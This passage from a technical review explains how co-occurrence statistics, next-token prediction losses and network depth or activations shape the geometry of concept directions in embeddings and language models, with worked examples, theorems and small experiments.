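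The experiment also changed less than deleting text would have. It altered only 144 of the 625 million cells in a finished table, whereas removing every sentence that mentions two months would also change the counts for the other words in those sentences. For analogies, Chiang and colleagues did remove the sentences. In both cases, no small set of word pairs is responsible for the geometry, which makes it robust but also makes its origin harder to isolate.

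### Hierarchies

Independent attributes explain parallelograms, and continuous ones such as time explain circles and curves. Karkada and colleagues also show that these shapes can occur together, because season and yes-or-no attributes each get their own set of eigenvectors if they affect co-occurrence independently. But many concepts form hierarchies, in which an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. Park and colleagues had found that language models represent such concepts with a regular geometry, which Karkada and colleagues did not explain.

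A few months after the symmetry paper, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, which shares two of its authors, offered a similar explanation based on distance in WordNet instead of distance in time. WordNet is a database that links each noun to more general ones. On Wikipedia, the average entry of $M^\star$ for two words falls roughly exponentially with the number of links between them.

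In a tree where every branch divides in two, swapping the two sides of any branch point leaves all distances unchanged. Because of this symmetry, each eigenvector either depends only on a word's level in the tree or contrasts the two sides of a single branch point. The paper proves that if co-occurrence falls with distance, the strongest contrast at a high branch point is at least as strong as any contrast at the branch points below it.

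One taxonomy has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. The researchers fitted the table entry for each pair of words as $1.967\,e^{-1.235h}$, where $h$ is the number of links between them. The leading eigenvalues of this seven-by-seven table are 3.5 for a mode shared by all the words, 2.7 for plants against animals, and 1.8 each for flowers against trees and birds against fish. Saxe and colleagues' network learned the distinctions among living things in the same order, but it had to predict a list of properties, whereas here the hierarchy comes from word counts alone.

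To test the prediction more widely, the researchers sampled 15-word trees from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each top word, and measured how much the leading eigenvectors of the real embeddings overlapped with the predicted ones. The overlap was much higher than with shuffled labels, both in embeddings computed from $M^\star$ and in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B. The fitted exponential also reproduced a pattern reported by Park and colleagues, in which the step from a general concept to a more specific one is nearly perpendicular to the general concept's vector. They had derived it from the requirement that a model can change one concept without disturbing another, but word counts seem to be enough to produce it. Shuffled labels are an easy baseline, though, since almost any arrangement that keeps related words together would beat them. The test also excluded words with more than one meaning.

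## Does next-token prediction teach a linear model the same things?

A linear model trained to predict the next token learns much the same kind of features as word2vec, which are patterns in a table of word statistics, and it usually learns the strongest first. But the columns of its table are contexts instead of words. With cross-entropy, the loss that large language models use, very long training also reduces the table to a record of which words can follow each context, regardless of how often they do. Zhao and Thrampoulidis proved the strongest-first order only for a simpler loss, and they found a way of weighting the training examples that nearly removes it.

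### Next-word frequencies

In the zero-layer transformer of Elhage and colleagues, the score of next token $j$ after token $i$ is $x_{ij}=w_i\cdot u_j$, the inner product of an embedding and an unembedding vector, and the softmax gives the probability $q(j|i)$. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, averaged over the text. If token $j$ follows token $i$ with frequency $p(j|i)$ in the corpus, the derivative of the loss is

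$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial x_{ij}} = P_i\left[q(j|i)-p(j|i)\right].$$

This is zero only when the predicted probabilities equal the actual frequencies. A model with enough dimensions therefore learns how often each word follows the last one, and nothing else. Its scores are

$$x_{ij} = \log p(j|i)+c_i = \log\frac{P_{i\to j}}{P_iP_j}+\log P_j + c_i ,$$

where $P_{i\to j}$ is the frequency of the ordered pair and $c_i$ can be any constant, because a softmax ignores a constant added to every score.

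The first term on the right is PMI, computed from neighbouring words in order. The target is therefore close to the one Levy and Goldberg found for word2vec, with two differences. First, the term $\log P_j$ gives common words a high score after almost any word. Word2vec has no such term because common words also appear in its fake pairs. Second, the table is no longer symmetric, since "Obama" follows "Barack" far more often than the reverse. Each token therefore needs two vectors, and singular vectors replace eigenvectors.

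Pairs that never occur have a target score of minus infinity. The gradient on such a pair is $P_iq(j|i)$, which shrinks but never reaches zero, so the score keeps falling for as long as training lasts.

### A vector for every context

A large model uses far more than the last token. Zhao and Thrampoulidis give every distinct context its own free vector. The scores for $V$ words and $m$ contexts then form a $V\times m$ matrix $WH$, where the rows of $W$ are word vectors and the columns of $H$ are context vectors. This is a two-layer linear network whose inputs are one-hot contexts. They justify the free vectors by assuming that a large enough network could place each context's vector wherever the loss is lowest. The assumption comes from research on neural collapse, in which well-trained classifiers give all examples of a class nearly the same internal vector.

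Let $S$ be the table with a 1 wherever a word follows a context at least once in the training text, and a 0 elsewhere. Zhao, Thrampoulidis and two co-authors showed earlier in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) that training with cross-entropy splits the scores into a part that converges and a part that grows without limit. Suppose "sat" follows a context nine times as often as "ran", and "is" never does. The gap between the scores for "sat" and "ran" settles at $\log 9\approx2.2$, while the gap between either of them and "is" keeps growing. After enough training, the 2.2 is negligible by comparison, and the directions of all the vectors depend only on $S$.

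To describe these directions, Zhao and Thrampoulidis subtract each column's average from its entries:

$$\tilde S = \left(I-\tfrac1V\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\right)S .$$

The centring comes from cross-entropy. Predicted and actual probabilities both sum to one, so the gradients in each column sum to zero and don't push any context's average score up or down. The singular vectors of $\tilde S$ then give the directions of the word and context vectors. This relies on them matching the singular vectors of the growing part of the scores, which has been proved only in symmetric cases, though experiments support it more widely.

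Ordinary training also stays far from this limit, so frequencies should continue to matter. When the gap between "sat" and "is" reaches 10, "is" has about 1/22,000 of the probability of "sat", and little loss is left to remove. The gap of 2.2 between "sat" and "ran" is still more than a fifth as large. Some zeros in $S$ are also accidents of sampling, as Zhao and Thrampoulidis acknowledge, because a corpus doesn't contain every possible continuation.

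### Three contexts and four words

Suppose a tiny corpus has three contexts. "Sat" or "ran" can follow context A, "the cat", and context B, "the dog". "Is" or "was" can follow context C, "the answer". If these four words are the whole vocabulary, each column of $S$ has an average of ½, and centring gives

| Next word | A: "the cat" | B: "the dog" | C: "the answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| sat | ½ | ½ | −½ |
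| ran | ½ | ½ | −½ |
| is | −½ | −½ | ½ |
| was | −½ | −½ | ½ |

Every row is a multiple of the top one, so there is a single mode:

$$\tilde S=\sqrt3\;\cdot\;\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\-1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\cdot\tfrac1{\sqrt3}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its strength is $\sqrt3$. The pattern over words separates "sat" and "ran" from "is" and "was", and the pattern over contexts separates A and B from C. A one-dimensional model fitted to this table gives "sat" and "ran" the embedding 0.66 and the other two words −0.66, while A and B get 0.76 and C gets −0.76. "The cat" and "the dog" have the same vector only because the same words can follow them. All three contexts begin with "the", but this has no effect because the model doesn't use the individual words in a context.

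The result depends on the size of the vocabulary. Adding another 996 words that never follow these contexts would lower the column averages to 0.002. The model would then have two modes, one for each group of contexts, with strengths of about 2.00 and 1.41. Centring merges the groups into a single contrast only when every word in the vocabulary follows one group or the other.

### Grammar before topics

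Zhao and Thrampoulidis built $\tilde S$ from two small corpora, one of simple children's stories (TinyStories) and one from Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words and 10,000 frequent contexts of two to six tokens. Most individual modes were not interpretable, but combinations of them were. Each word has a positive or negative entry in each mode, so the signs in the first five modes sort the vocabulary into up to 32 groups. Some of these groups contained mainly past-tense verbs, prepositions or proper names, and in the Wikipedia text also months and numbers. In the stories, the first two signs identified verbs, the third separated past from present, and the fifth separated out the "-ing" forms. Contexts ending in phrases such as "want to" had the same signs as infinitives, and those ending in "was so" had the same signs as adjectives.

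Word2vec's leading components on Wikipedia were topics such as biography and government, whereas these groups are mostly grammatical. Zhao and Thrampoulidis attribute this to small samples and simple contexts, and they found richer meanings when they sorted the output vectors of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, in the same way. The task probably contributes too, since grammar strongly constrains the next word, while word2vec ignores word order within its window. The evidence is word clouds, and the researchers chose the number of modes that gave the most readable groups.

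### What the proofs cover

To find the order in which the model learns modes, Zhao and Thrampoulidis replaced cross-entropy with the square loss $\lVert\tilde S-WH\rVert^2$. This loss counts each distinct context once, however often it occurs, which whitens the inputs. The logistic curves of Saxe and colleagues then apply, and a mode of strength $\sigma$ appears after a time proportional to $1/\sigma$. The proof assumes aligned initial weights, but simulations from small random weights looked similar.

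| Result | Square loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Final vectors | Proved: the factors of $\tilde S$ | Proved for $d\ge V$: the factors of the growing part of the scores |
| Strong modes first | Proved for an aligned start | Seen in experiments |
| Fewer dimensions than words | The $d$ strongest modes | Conjectured: the $d$ strongest modes |

(The cross-entropy proof adds a small penalty on large weights and lets it shrink to zero, as a substitute for training forever.)

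Under cross-entropy the modes interact, so there is no formula for their growth. In simulations they grew without limit, but the ones that ended up largest also began growing rapidly first. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also trained a two-layer transformer on sentences about what different organisms do. It learned broad classes, such as animals and plants, by epoch 20 and finer ones, such as organisms that live in water, between epochs 40 and 200. This network is nonlinear and was trained with cross-entropy, so learning broad classes before finer ones is not limited to the square loss, though the dataset was small and artificial.

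The square-loss theory could also get the early order of learning wrong where frequencies are very uneven, because it uses $\tilde S$ throughout training. At the start of training, all scores are close to zero and every word has a predicted probability of about $1/V$, so cross-entropy changes each score in proportion to $p-1/V$. Suppose "sat" follows "the cat" 90% of the time and "ran" 10%, in the vocabulary of four. The changes are then proportional to 0.65 for "sat", −0.15 for "ran", and −0.25 for each of the other two words. Training at first lowers the score of "ran", although "ran" can follow "the cat". The early modes of cross-entropy therefore come from frequencies, and only the final ones come from $S$.

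### Reweighting can remove the order

In the simplest imbalanced dataset, each context has exactly one next word. For example, two common words might each follow ten contexts, and two rare words might each follow one context. The table $\tilde S$ then has three modes, and by the $1/\sigma$ rule a model learns to tell the rare words apart last.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, multiply each example's squared error by a weight proportional to one over the square root of its word's frequency. At the start of training, the speeds of the modes are the singular values of the weighted table. A word with $n$ contexts contributes $n$ columns, each scaled by $1/\sqrt n$, and the squares of these factors add up to 1 whatever $n$ is. Common and rare words therefore contribute equally. For a ratio of ten to one, their formulas give these times:

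| What the mode distinguishes | Strength | Time, unweighted | Time, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two common words | 3.16 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Common from rare words | 2.35 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| The two rare words | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Only ratios within a column are meaningful, because scaling all the weights rescales time. Their 2025 paper concluded that reweighting makes a model learn all modes at once. By the 2026 theorem, the model learns them nearly at once, with the distinction between common and rare words coming slightly later. If the ratio of common to rare examples is $R$, the last mode takes $\sqrt R$ times as long to learn as the first without reweighting, and at most $\sqrt2$ times as long with it. The final scores are the same either way, since the model has enough dimensions to fit everything.

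The order of learning therefore depends on the loss as well as the data. Zhao and Thrampoulidis saw the same effect in a nonlinear model, a three-layer convolutional network trained with cross-entropy on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With an unweighted loss, the network told the common digits apart by step 40, separated common from rare digits by step 150, and told the rare ones apart only at step 183. With a weighted loss, it had improved on all four by step 70. The details varied with the choice of digits, since zeros and ones are easier to tell apart than twos and threes, but weighting always helped the rare digits.

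Reweighting removes the part of the order of learning that comes from unequal frequencies, but not the part that comes from overlapping categories, so not every order is an artefact. In the earlier example of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, all four items are equally common. Weights based on frequency would therefore be equal, and animals would still separate from plants before the canary separated from the salmon. Text has both unequal frequencies and overlapping categories. Weights can also sharpen the order, as the equalizing weights did in QWEM.

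### Why concepts become directions

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues ask why next-token prediction should make king minus queen parallel to man minus woman. Their artificial language has $m$ yes-or-no concepts, and each combination of values is one token. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender, so either "king" or "queen" can follow. As in Zhao and Thrampoulidis's model, each context has a free vector, here called $f$, and each token has a vector $g$.

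In a context that leaves gender open, the log odds of "king" against "queen" are $f\cdot(g_{\text{king}}-g_{\text{queen}})$, where $f$ is the context vector. Suppose the model gives the same odds of male against female in all such contexts and for all such pairs of words. Then $g_{\text{king}}-g_{\text{queen}}$ and $g_{\text{man}}-g_{\text{woman}}$ have the same inner product with every such context vector, so they can differ only in directions perpendicular to all of them. The condition holds if the concepts are independent. Korchinski and colleagues make the same assumption in their explanation of analogies. Jiang and colleagues consider the condition too strict for language, where concepts depend on one another.

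Their main argument therefore concerns contexts that do settle gender, where one word of each pair is impossible and the gap in scores has to grow forever. Let the vector of a context that settles on male be $(1,1)$ and that of a context that settles on female be $(-1,1)$. King minus queen, written $(x,y)$, needs a positive inner product with the first vector and a negative one with the second. Both $(1,0.5)$ and $(1,-0.5)$ qualify, and lengthening either would bring the loss as close to zero as desired. But gradient descent on the loss

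$$e^{-(x+y)}+e^{-(x-y)}$$

shrinks $y$ as it increases $x$, because $e^x\sinh y$ stays constant when the steps are small. If king minus queen starts at $(0.3, 0.5)$, it later passes through about $(5, 0.005)$. If man minus woman starts at $(-0.2,-0.4)$, it passes through about $(5,-0.002)$. They began pointing in quite different directions, and both end up along $(1,0)$.

*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) calls such a preference among equally good solutions an implicit bias because it comes from the loss and the training algorithm, not from an explicit penalty. Jiang and colleagues prove this bias for fixed context vectors. When context and word vectors train together, they prove that both kinds of difference vector align, provided that the vectors start at right angles and with equal lengths. Both theorems cover only the part of the task in which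 the model sees contexts that settle a single concept, and they replace the full cross-entropy with an exponential loss. They argue that this part dominates because words with zero probability require the largest scores. Such words also cause the scores in Zhao and Thrampoulidis's model to grow without limit.

They then trained the full model on random data with three to seven concepts that depended on one another. The difference vectors for each concept had average cosine similarities of 0.97 to 1.00, so the concepts did not have to be independent for these vectors to align. Vectors for different concepts were nearly at right angles. In the language model LLaMA-2-7B, the difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences aligned better with related differences between output vectors than with unrelated ones. The similarities were much weaker than in the simulations, and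 Jiang and colleagues rightly call the alignment partial.

Their model takes the concepts as given. It gives a reason why gender would become a direction, but it doesn't explain why a network would pick out gender in the first place. The modes of a co-occurrence table do explain this.

### Linear predictors that write out their steps

A next-token predictor can also use its own output as input, which greatly extends what a linear model can compute. For example, no single linear threshold can compute the exclusive or of two bits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. But a model can first write a token $z$ that is 1 if $x_1+x_2\ge2$ and 0 otherwise, and then write 1 if $x_1+x_2-2z\ge1$ and 0 otherwise. Each step is linear except for the choice of a token, which supplies the nonlinearity needed to compute the exclusive or.

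*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) generalizes this. A linear predictor can reproduce any circuit of $T$ threshold gates by writing $T$ tokens, one per gate. Such circuits can imitate any computer program with a polynomial increase in size, so a linear predictor can compute whatever a program can compute efficiently. If the training text shows the correct intermediate tokens, the predictor can also learn to do so, because each step is then an ordinary linear classification problem.

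This last condition matters most. One example is parity, the task of determining whether an unknown subset of $n$ bits contains an odd number of ones. Without intermediate steps, gradient-based methods need a number of training steps that grows exponentially with $n$. With intermediate steps, a linear predictor needs only on the order of $\log n$ extra tokens, but someone has to supply training texts that contain the right ones. Malach calls the number of these tokens the length complexity of a task and shows that a more powerful predictor can reduce it. If each intermediate step can compute the parity of $k$ bits, about $n/k$ tokens are enough, but each step becomes exponentially harder to learn as $k$ grows.

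The theory uses fixed token embeddings, so each predictor is linear in both its weights and its input. It has no hidden layer and learns no features in the sense used for word2vec. The theorems concern what a linear model can compute, not what it represents.

Malach uses a separate predictor for each position, and the amount of data his guarantee requires grows with the number of steps. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025), Joshi, Vardi and colleagues reuse one predictor at every step, so the number of examples needed does not depend on the length of the chain. They also analyse training without the intermediate steps, and attention arises naturally in one of their constructions. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies parity again, using predictors that apply a logistic function to fixed features. If the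 text contains the parity of the bits so far, the best predictor puts all its weight on a single feature, which extends that parity by one bit.

Malach also trained a linear model with 162 million parameters on TinyStories. It has an embedding of 256 numbers per token, a matrix that mixes the last 64 positions, and an output matrix. GPT-4 gave a grade out of ten to 50 of the linear model's stories and to stories from two small transformers. A separate program checked the grammar.

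| Model | Grammar | Creativity | Consistency | Plot | No grammar errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 33 million parameters | 8.0 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 62% |
| Transformer, 1 million parameters | 6.9 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 59% |
| Linear, 162 million parameters | 6.3 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 64% |

The linear model nearly matches the smaller transformer, but it has about 160 times as many parameters. Its sentences are often fine individually and odd together. In one story, a tired girl decides to take a nap, puts down a blanket, starts to cry and hears a noise, which turns out to be a nearby tree. (Malach's better-known result, 96.9% accuracy at multiplying four-digit numbers, came from a network with nonlinear activations.)

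The architecture explains some of this. For each possible next word, every earlier word adds an amount to the score that depends only on that earlier word and its position. "Not" and "good" contribute separately, so the scores after "not good" cannot contain anything specific to the combination.

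## What changes when layers and nonlinear activations are added?

Adding layers to a linear network can make a concept's direction more consistent across contexts, but it doesn't let the network compute anything new. Nonlinear activations let a network respond to combinations such as "not good" and store more features than it has dimensions, though they often make its concept directions less consistent. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) worked out how concept directions develop in linear networks and, under further assumptions, in very wide nonlinear ones.

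### Why a linear network cannot handle "not good"

Let $s$ be $+1$ for "good" and $-1$ for "bad", and let $c$ be $-1$ if the phrase contains "not" and $+1$ otherwise. The phrase is favourable when $sc=+1$ ("good", "not bad") and unfavourable when $sc=-1$ ("bad", "not good"). This rule is the exclusive or (XOR), written with signs instead of zeros and ones.

A linear network that receives $s$ and $c$ as separate inputs computes $f(s,c)=b+w_1s+w_2c$. Extra layers make no difference, because they multiply out to the same form. To get all four signs right, $f(1,1)$ and $f(-1,-1)$ must be positive, while $f(1,-1)$ and $f(-1,1)$ must be negative. But

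$$f(1,1)+f(-1,-1) = 2b = f(1,-1)+f(-1,1),$$

so the same number would have to be both positive and negative. No weights can do this, however long the network trains. With a square loss, the best it can do is to output zero for all four phrases.

Two hidden units with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, are enough to compute the product $sc$ when $s$ and $c$ are each $1$ or $-1$. If $[z]_+$ is the larger of $z$ and 0, then $sc = [s+c]_+ + [-s-c]_+ - 1$ in all four cases.

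The proof depends on how the input is coded. If "not good" were a single token with its own one-hot vector, a linear model could give it any score. For the same reason, word embeddings can contain a mode for the product of royalty and gender in the "king" and "queen" example. Each word is a separate input, so the model never has to combine "royal" with "female".

It helps to split any quantity that depends on $s$ and $c$ into four parts:

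$$\mathbf f(s,c) = \mathbf f_0 + s\,\mathbf f_S + c\,\mathbf f_C + sc\,\mathbf f_{SC}.$$

There are four combinations of $s$ and $c$ and four vectors on the right, so the split always exists and is unique. A linear network can strengthen or weaken an $sc$ part that is already in its input, but it can't create one.

### Gated linear networks

Gated linear networks fall between linear and nonlinear networks. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum, and a gate either passes the sum on or replaces it with zero. The gates depend on the input or its context, but training doesn't change them.

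Such a network can compute XOR with two hidden units that both receive the input $s$. The first unit's gate is open only when $c=+1$, the second's only when $c=-1$, and their output weights have opposite signs. The output is then $s$ when $c=+1$ and $-s$ when $c=-1$, which is $sc$. The training dynamics can still be solved because each path is active for only half the examples, and on that half it is a linear network with one hidden unit. Each path therefore follows the two-layer dynamics derived earlier, with a target of $1$ for the first path and $-1$ for the second.

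A ReLU unit is also a weighted sum with a gate that opens when the sum is positive. But the gate now depends on the weights, so it shifts during training and the equations no longer separate.

The solution with fixed gates assumes that somebody has chosen the right gates. Jarvis and colleagues studied a related problem with separate linear modules. In one of their datasets, an agent receives a description of one of eight objects (large or small, square or circle, red or blue) along with an input unique to that object. It has to output left and right turns, which depend only on the description, and an action unique to the object. The turns are easy to generalize because four randomly chosen objects are enough to determine the rule 91% of the time.

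An ordinary linear network doesn't learn this rule on its own. The description and the unique input always occur together, so the modes that produce the turns use both. Modular networks learned to rely on the description alone, but only when the modules split the task exactly between the turns and the unique actions. Jarvis and colleagues found the same for a convolutional network that labelled handwritten numbers from 0 to 999.

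### The abstraction score

The $sc$ part also determines whether a concept has a consistent direction. Yang and colleagues use coloured shapes as their example, with $s=\pm1$ for square or circle and $c=\pm1$ for red or blue. Average the network's internal vectors within each of the four classes and split these averages as above, writing $\boldsymbol\mu$ for the parts. Square minus circle is then

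$$\mathbf u_{\text{red}} = 2(\boldsymbol\mu_S+\boldsymbol\mu_{SC}), \qquad \mathbf u_{\text{blue}} = 2(\boldsymbol\mu_S-\boldsymbol\mu_{SC}).$$

The abstraction score is the cosine similarity between these two vectors. If the two parts are at right angles, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}, \qquad \nu=\left(\frac{|\boldsymbol\mu_{SC}|}{|\boldsymbol\mu_S|}\right)^2.$$

Yang and colleagues call $S$ the signal mode, $SC$ the noise mode and $\nu$ the inverse signal-to-noise ratio. "Noise" here means that the mode makes the shape direction depend on colour, not that it is random. A network that has to compute XOR would need only this mode. A score of 1 means the shape direction is the same for both colours, and −1 means it reverses.

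The formula also applies to word analogies. In the earlier example based on raw co-occurrence ratios, the eigenvalue for the product of royalty and gender was 0.6 times the eigenvalue for gender. With that ratio, the formula gives the same cosine as before, 0.25.

The score affects how well a linear probe transfers. Suppose a researcher finds the shape direction from red objects and uses it to classify blue ones, placing the boundary midway between the blue averages. If the readings are roughly Gaussian, the error rate is

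$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\mathbf u_{\text{blue}}|}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the readings within a class and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $|\mathbf u_{\text{blue}}|/2\sigma$ is 2, the probe makes 2% errors at a score of 1, 5% at 0.82, 16% at 0.5 and 50% at zero. With a negative score it is wrong more often than right.

### A solvable model of concept directions

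To solve for the score during training, Yang and colleagues start with a two-layer linear network and make two assumptions. The first is that the readout, the matrix from the hidden layer to the output, is always optimal for the current hidden vectors. This would be accurate if the readout learned much faster than the layer before it. A penalty of strength $1/\gamma$ discourages large readout weights.

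The second assumption is symmetry. Swapping squares with circles everywhere, or red with blue, must not change the inner products between examples for the inputs, the targets or the initial hidden vectors. All three then have the same modes, and each mode evolves independently. Earlier solutions for unwhitened inputs needed a similar condition.

If mode $m$ has strength $x_m$ in the inputs, $y_m$ in the targets and $\lambda_m$ in the hidden layer, it obeys

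$$\frac{d\lambda_m}{dt} = \frac{2\gamma\,x_m y_m\,\lambda_m}{(1+\gamma\lambda_m)^2}.$$

While $\lambda_m$ is small, it grows exponentially at the rate $2\gamma x_my_m$. Once it is large, its growth rate is proportional to $x_my_m/\lambda_m$, so $\lambda_m$ grows as $\sqrt{x_my_mt}$. It never stops, because the penalty applies only to the readout, and longer hidden vectors allow smaller readout weights. The ratio of noise to signal, however, settles at $\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}$, where $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$ are the ratios in the inputs and targets. The final score is therefore

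$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}.$$

For example, if $\nu_x=0.25$ and $\nu_y=0.04$, the input score is 0.60 and the target score is 0.92. The hidden layer ends with a ratio of $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$ and a score of 0.82.

The final score is perfect if either the inputs or the targets are free of noise. Targets that label each object's shape and colour have no $sc$ part, so a linear classifier should end with a score of 1. Jiang and colleagues had also proved perfect alignment for a simplified form of next-token prediction, though language models fall far short of it. Based on the formula, noisy targets could be one reason. Yang and colleagues argue that targets in next-token prediction can contain substantial noise, but they didn't measure $\nu_y$ for text.

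### The effect of depth

With $L$ hidden layers, Yang and colleagues assume that every layer amplifies a given mode equally. The final hidden layer then ends with the ratio

$$\nu_\infty = \nu_x^{\,1/(L+1)}\;\nu_y^{\,L/(L+1)}.$$

This is a weighted geometric mean in which the targets have $L$ times the weight of the inputs. Adding layers therefore moves the final score closer to the targets' score, which helps only if the targets are cleaner than the inputs.

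| Hidden layers | Final score, $\nu_x=0.25$, $\nu_y=0.04$ | Final score, $\nu_x=0.04$, $\nu_y=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Infinitely many | 0.92 | 0.60 |

The score also changes steadily from layer to layer, because the logarithm of the ratio changes in equal steps from the inputs to the final hidden layer. In the six-layer network with clean targets, the score rises from 0.60 in the inputs to 0.68, 0.74, 0.80, 0.84, 0.87 and finally 0.90. Each of these layers could be merged with the next without changing the output, so they differ only in how they represent the four classes.

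### Why the score overshoots

During training, the score can rise above its final value and then fall back. In the example with one hidden layer, the noise mode's initial growth rate is only 1% of the signal mode's, because $\nu_x\nu_y=0.01$. The signal mode therefore grows large while the noise mode hardly changes, and the score moves towards 1. The signal mode then grows more slowly, but the noise mode is still growing exponentially, so the ratio of noise to signal rises until it reaches 0.1.

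The size of the overshoot depends on the initial weights. Let $\kappa$ be $\gamma$ times the initial strength of the signal mode, and let the hidden layer start with the same noise ratio as the inputs, as it does on average with random weights. For the same example, Yang and colleagues' equations give a peak score of 0.999 at $\kappa=0.01$, 0.93 at $\kappa=1$ and 0.82 at $\kappa=100$. The score is nearly perfect for a while when the initial weights are small, which produces rich training, but has no noticeable overshoot when they are large. When the hidden layer starts with the inputs' noise ratio, the theorem applies only if the targets are cleaner than the inputs.

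The time the score spends near 1 grows as $\log(1/\kappa)$, while the time it takes to get there stays bounded. A network with small initial weights may therefore seem to have a permanently perfect score if training stops before the noise mode grows enough to lower it. For such networks, the final-score formula may describe a stage of training that no practical run reaches.

The overshoot is also the part of the theory most likely to be wrong if the first assumption fails. Yang and colleagues compared a network with the optimal readout to one trained in the ordinary way, with both layers learning at the same rate. The two networks differed most early in training, when the one with the optimal readout reached its peak, and became close later. The researchers conclude that the assumption is useful for later training but does not accurately describe the beginning.

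### Tests on images

Yang and colleagues tested whether these effects occur in realistic networks by training small ResNets, convolutional networks whose blocks add their output to their input. The images, from the computer-generated dataset 3dshapes, showed a red or blue cube or sphere. The floor and wall colours and the object's size and orientation varied freely. The targets included an $sc$ part of known strength, and the researchers ran each setting 20 times with different random seeds.

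All three trends went in the predicted direction. The highest score during training fell as the variance of the initial weights increased from 0.03 to 30. The final score rose as depth increased from two blocks to eight, and within the eight-block network it rose from earlier to later layers. In a separate convolutional network, the score didn't rise steadily and levelled off well below 1. The overshoot therefore doesn't seem to be only an artefact of the optimal readout.

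These experiments test the direction of each change, not the formulas' exact values. The networks use ReLU activations, so the linear formulas shouldn't hold exactly, and other theories could also predict that deeper layers are more consistent. But the linear model correctly predicted the direction of the effect for both depth and initial scale, which are quite different manipulations.

### What activations do to concept directions

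A nonlinear network has two places to measure the score: in the preactivations, which are the weighted sums that enter the hidden units, and in the activations that come out. Yang and colleagues study two-layer networks with infinitely many hidden units. They assume that each unit's preactivations across the dataset are an independent draw from the same Gaussian distribution. In this setting they prove an attenuation law:

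$$\alpha_{\text{activations}} = A\,\alpha_{\text{preactivations}}, \qquad 0\le A\le1.$$

The activation function can leave a positive score unchanged or lower it, but can't raise it. The proof covers leaky ReLU (including ordinary ReLU), which multiplies negative inputs by a number between 0 and 1, and erf, a smooth S-shaped function. The same result is conjectured for other activations.

An example shows how ReLU lowers the score. Suppose a hidden unit's preactivations are $a+b$ for a red square, $-a+b$ for a red circle, $a-b$ for a blue square and $-a-b$ for a blue circle. Before ReLU, the difference between square and circle is $2a$ for both colours, so the score is 1. With $a=1$ and $b=3$, the outputs after ReLU are 4 for red squares, 2 for red circles and 0 for both kinds of blue object, so the unit distinguishes shapes only when they are red. With $b=-3$ instead, it does so only when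 they are blue. If $a$ and $b$ are independent and Gaussian with equal variance, the score over all units drops from 1 to $1/(\pi-1)\approx0.47$.

Erf doesn't lower the score in this example. It is an odd function, so reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output. The preactivations for a blue circle and a red square are exact opposites, as are those for a blue square and a red circle, so the two differences remain equal after the activation.

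Activation functions also affect what a network learns. With erf, the final score in the preactivations stays close to the linear formula if the inputs to erf are scaled down enough to fall on its nearly straight part and the penalty on the readout is weak. ReLU makes the final score depend more on the inputs and less on the targets. This is clearest when the targets contain no noise, so that a linear network would always end with a perfect score. For data with equally strong shape and colour signals and zero overall average, Yang and colleagues' formula gives these scores:

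| $\nu_x$ | Score of the inputs | Final score, linear | Final score, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.33 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 3.5 | −0.56 | 1 | 0 |
| 6.5 | −0.73 | 1 | −0.33 |

As the noise in the inputs grows without limit, the ReLU score approaches −1. The sign reverses only when the shape directions in the raw inputs strongly oppose each other. A linear network overcomes this opposition if the targets are clean, but a ReLU network doesn't.

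The dependence on the inputs can help when the inputs are cleaner. For $\nu_x=0.6$, $\nu_y=0.1$ and a leaky ReLU that halves negative inputs, the final score is 0.65, compared with 0.61 from the linear formula. Yang and colleagues conjecture that this is one reason activations like ReLU work well for next-token prediction, where nobody can design clean targets. They don't test this, but the theory fits earlier experiments in which networks with tanh, another S-shaped activation, often had more consistent concept directions than networks with ReLU.

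### Removing an activation from Gemma

If activation functions blur concept directions, removing one might make those directions easier to find. Yang and colleagues tried this on Gemma 4 E2B, a small, open language model from Google with 35 layers. In the last layer's MLP, they replaced GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU, with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. They then recorded the model's final internal vectors.

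The concepts were translations between 18 pairs of languages, such as English and Spanish. Each language pair had 80 word pairs, such as "water" and "agua", and its score was the average cosine similarity between the difference vectors of those word pairs. A linear probe was also trained on half the word pairs to tell which language a word belonged to, and tested on the other half.

| | With GELU | With the identity |
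|---|---|---|
| Average abstraction score | 0.207 | 0.242 |
| Average probe accuracy | 94.4% | 95.3% |

The score rose for all 18 concepts. Probe accuracy stayed the same or improved for 17 of them and fell from 85.0% to 83.8% for the other, French and Spanish.

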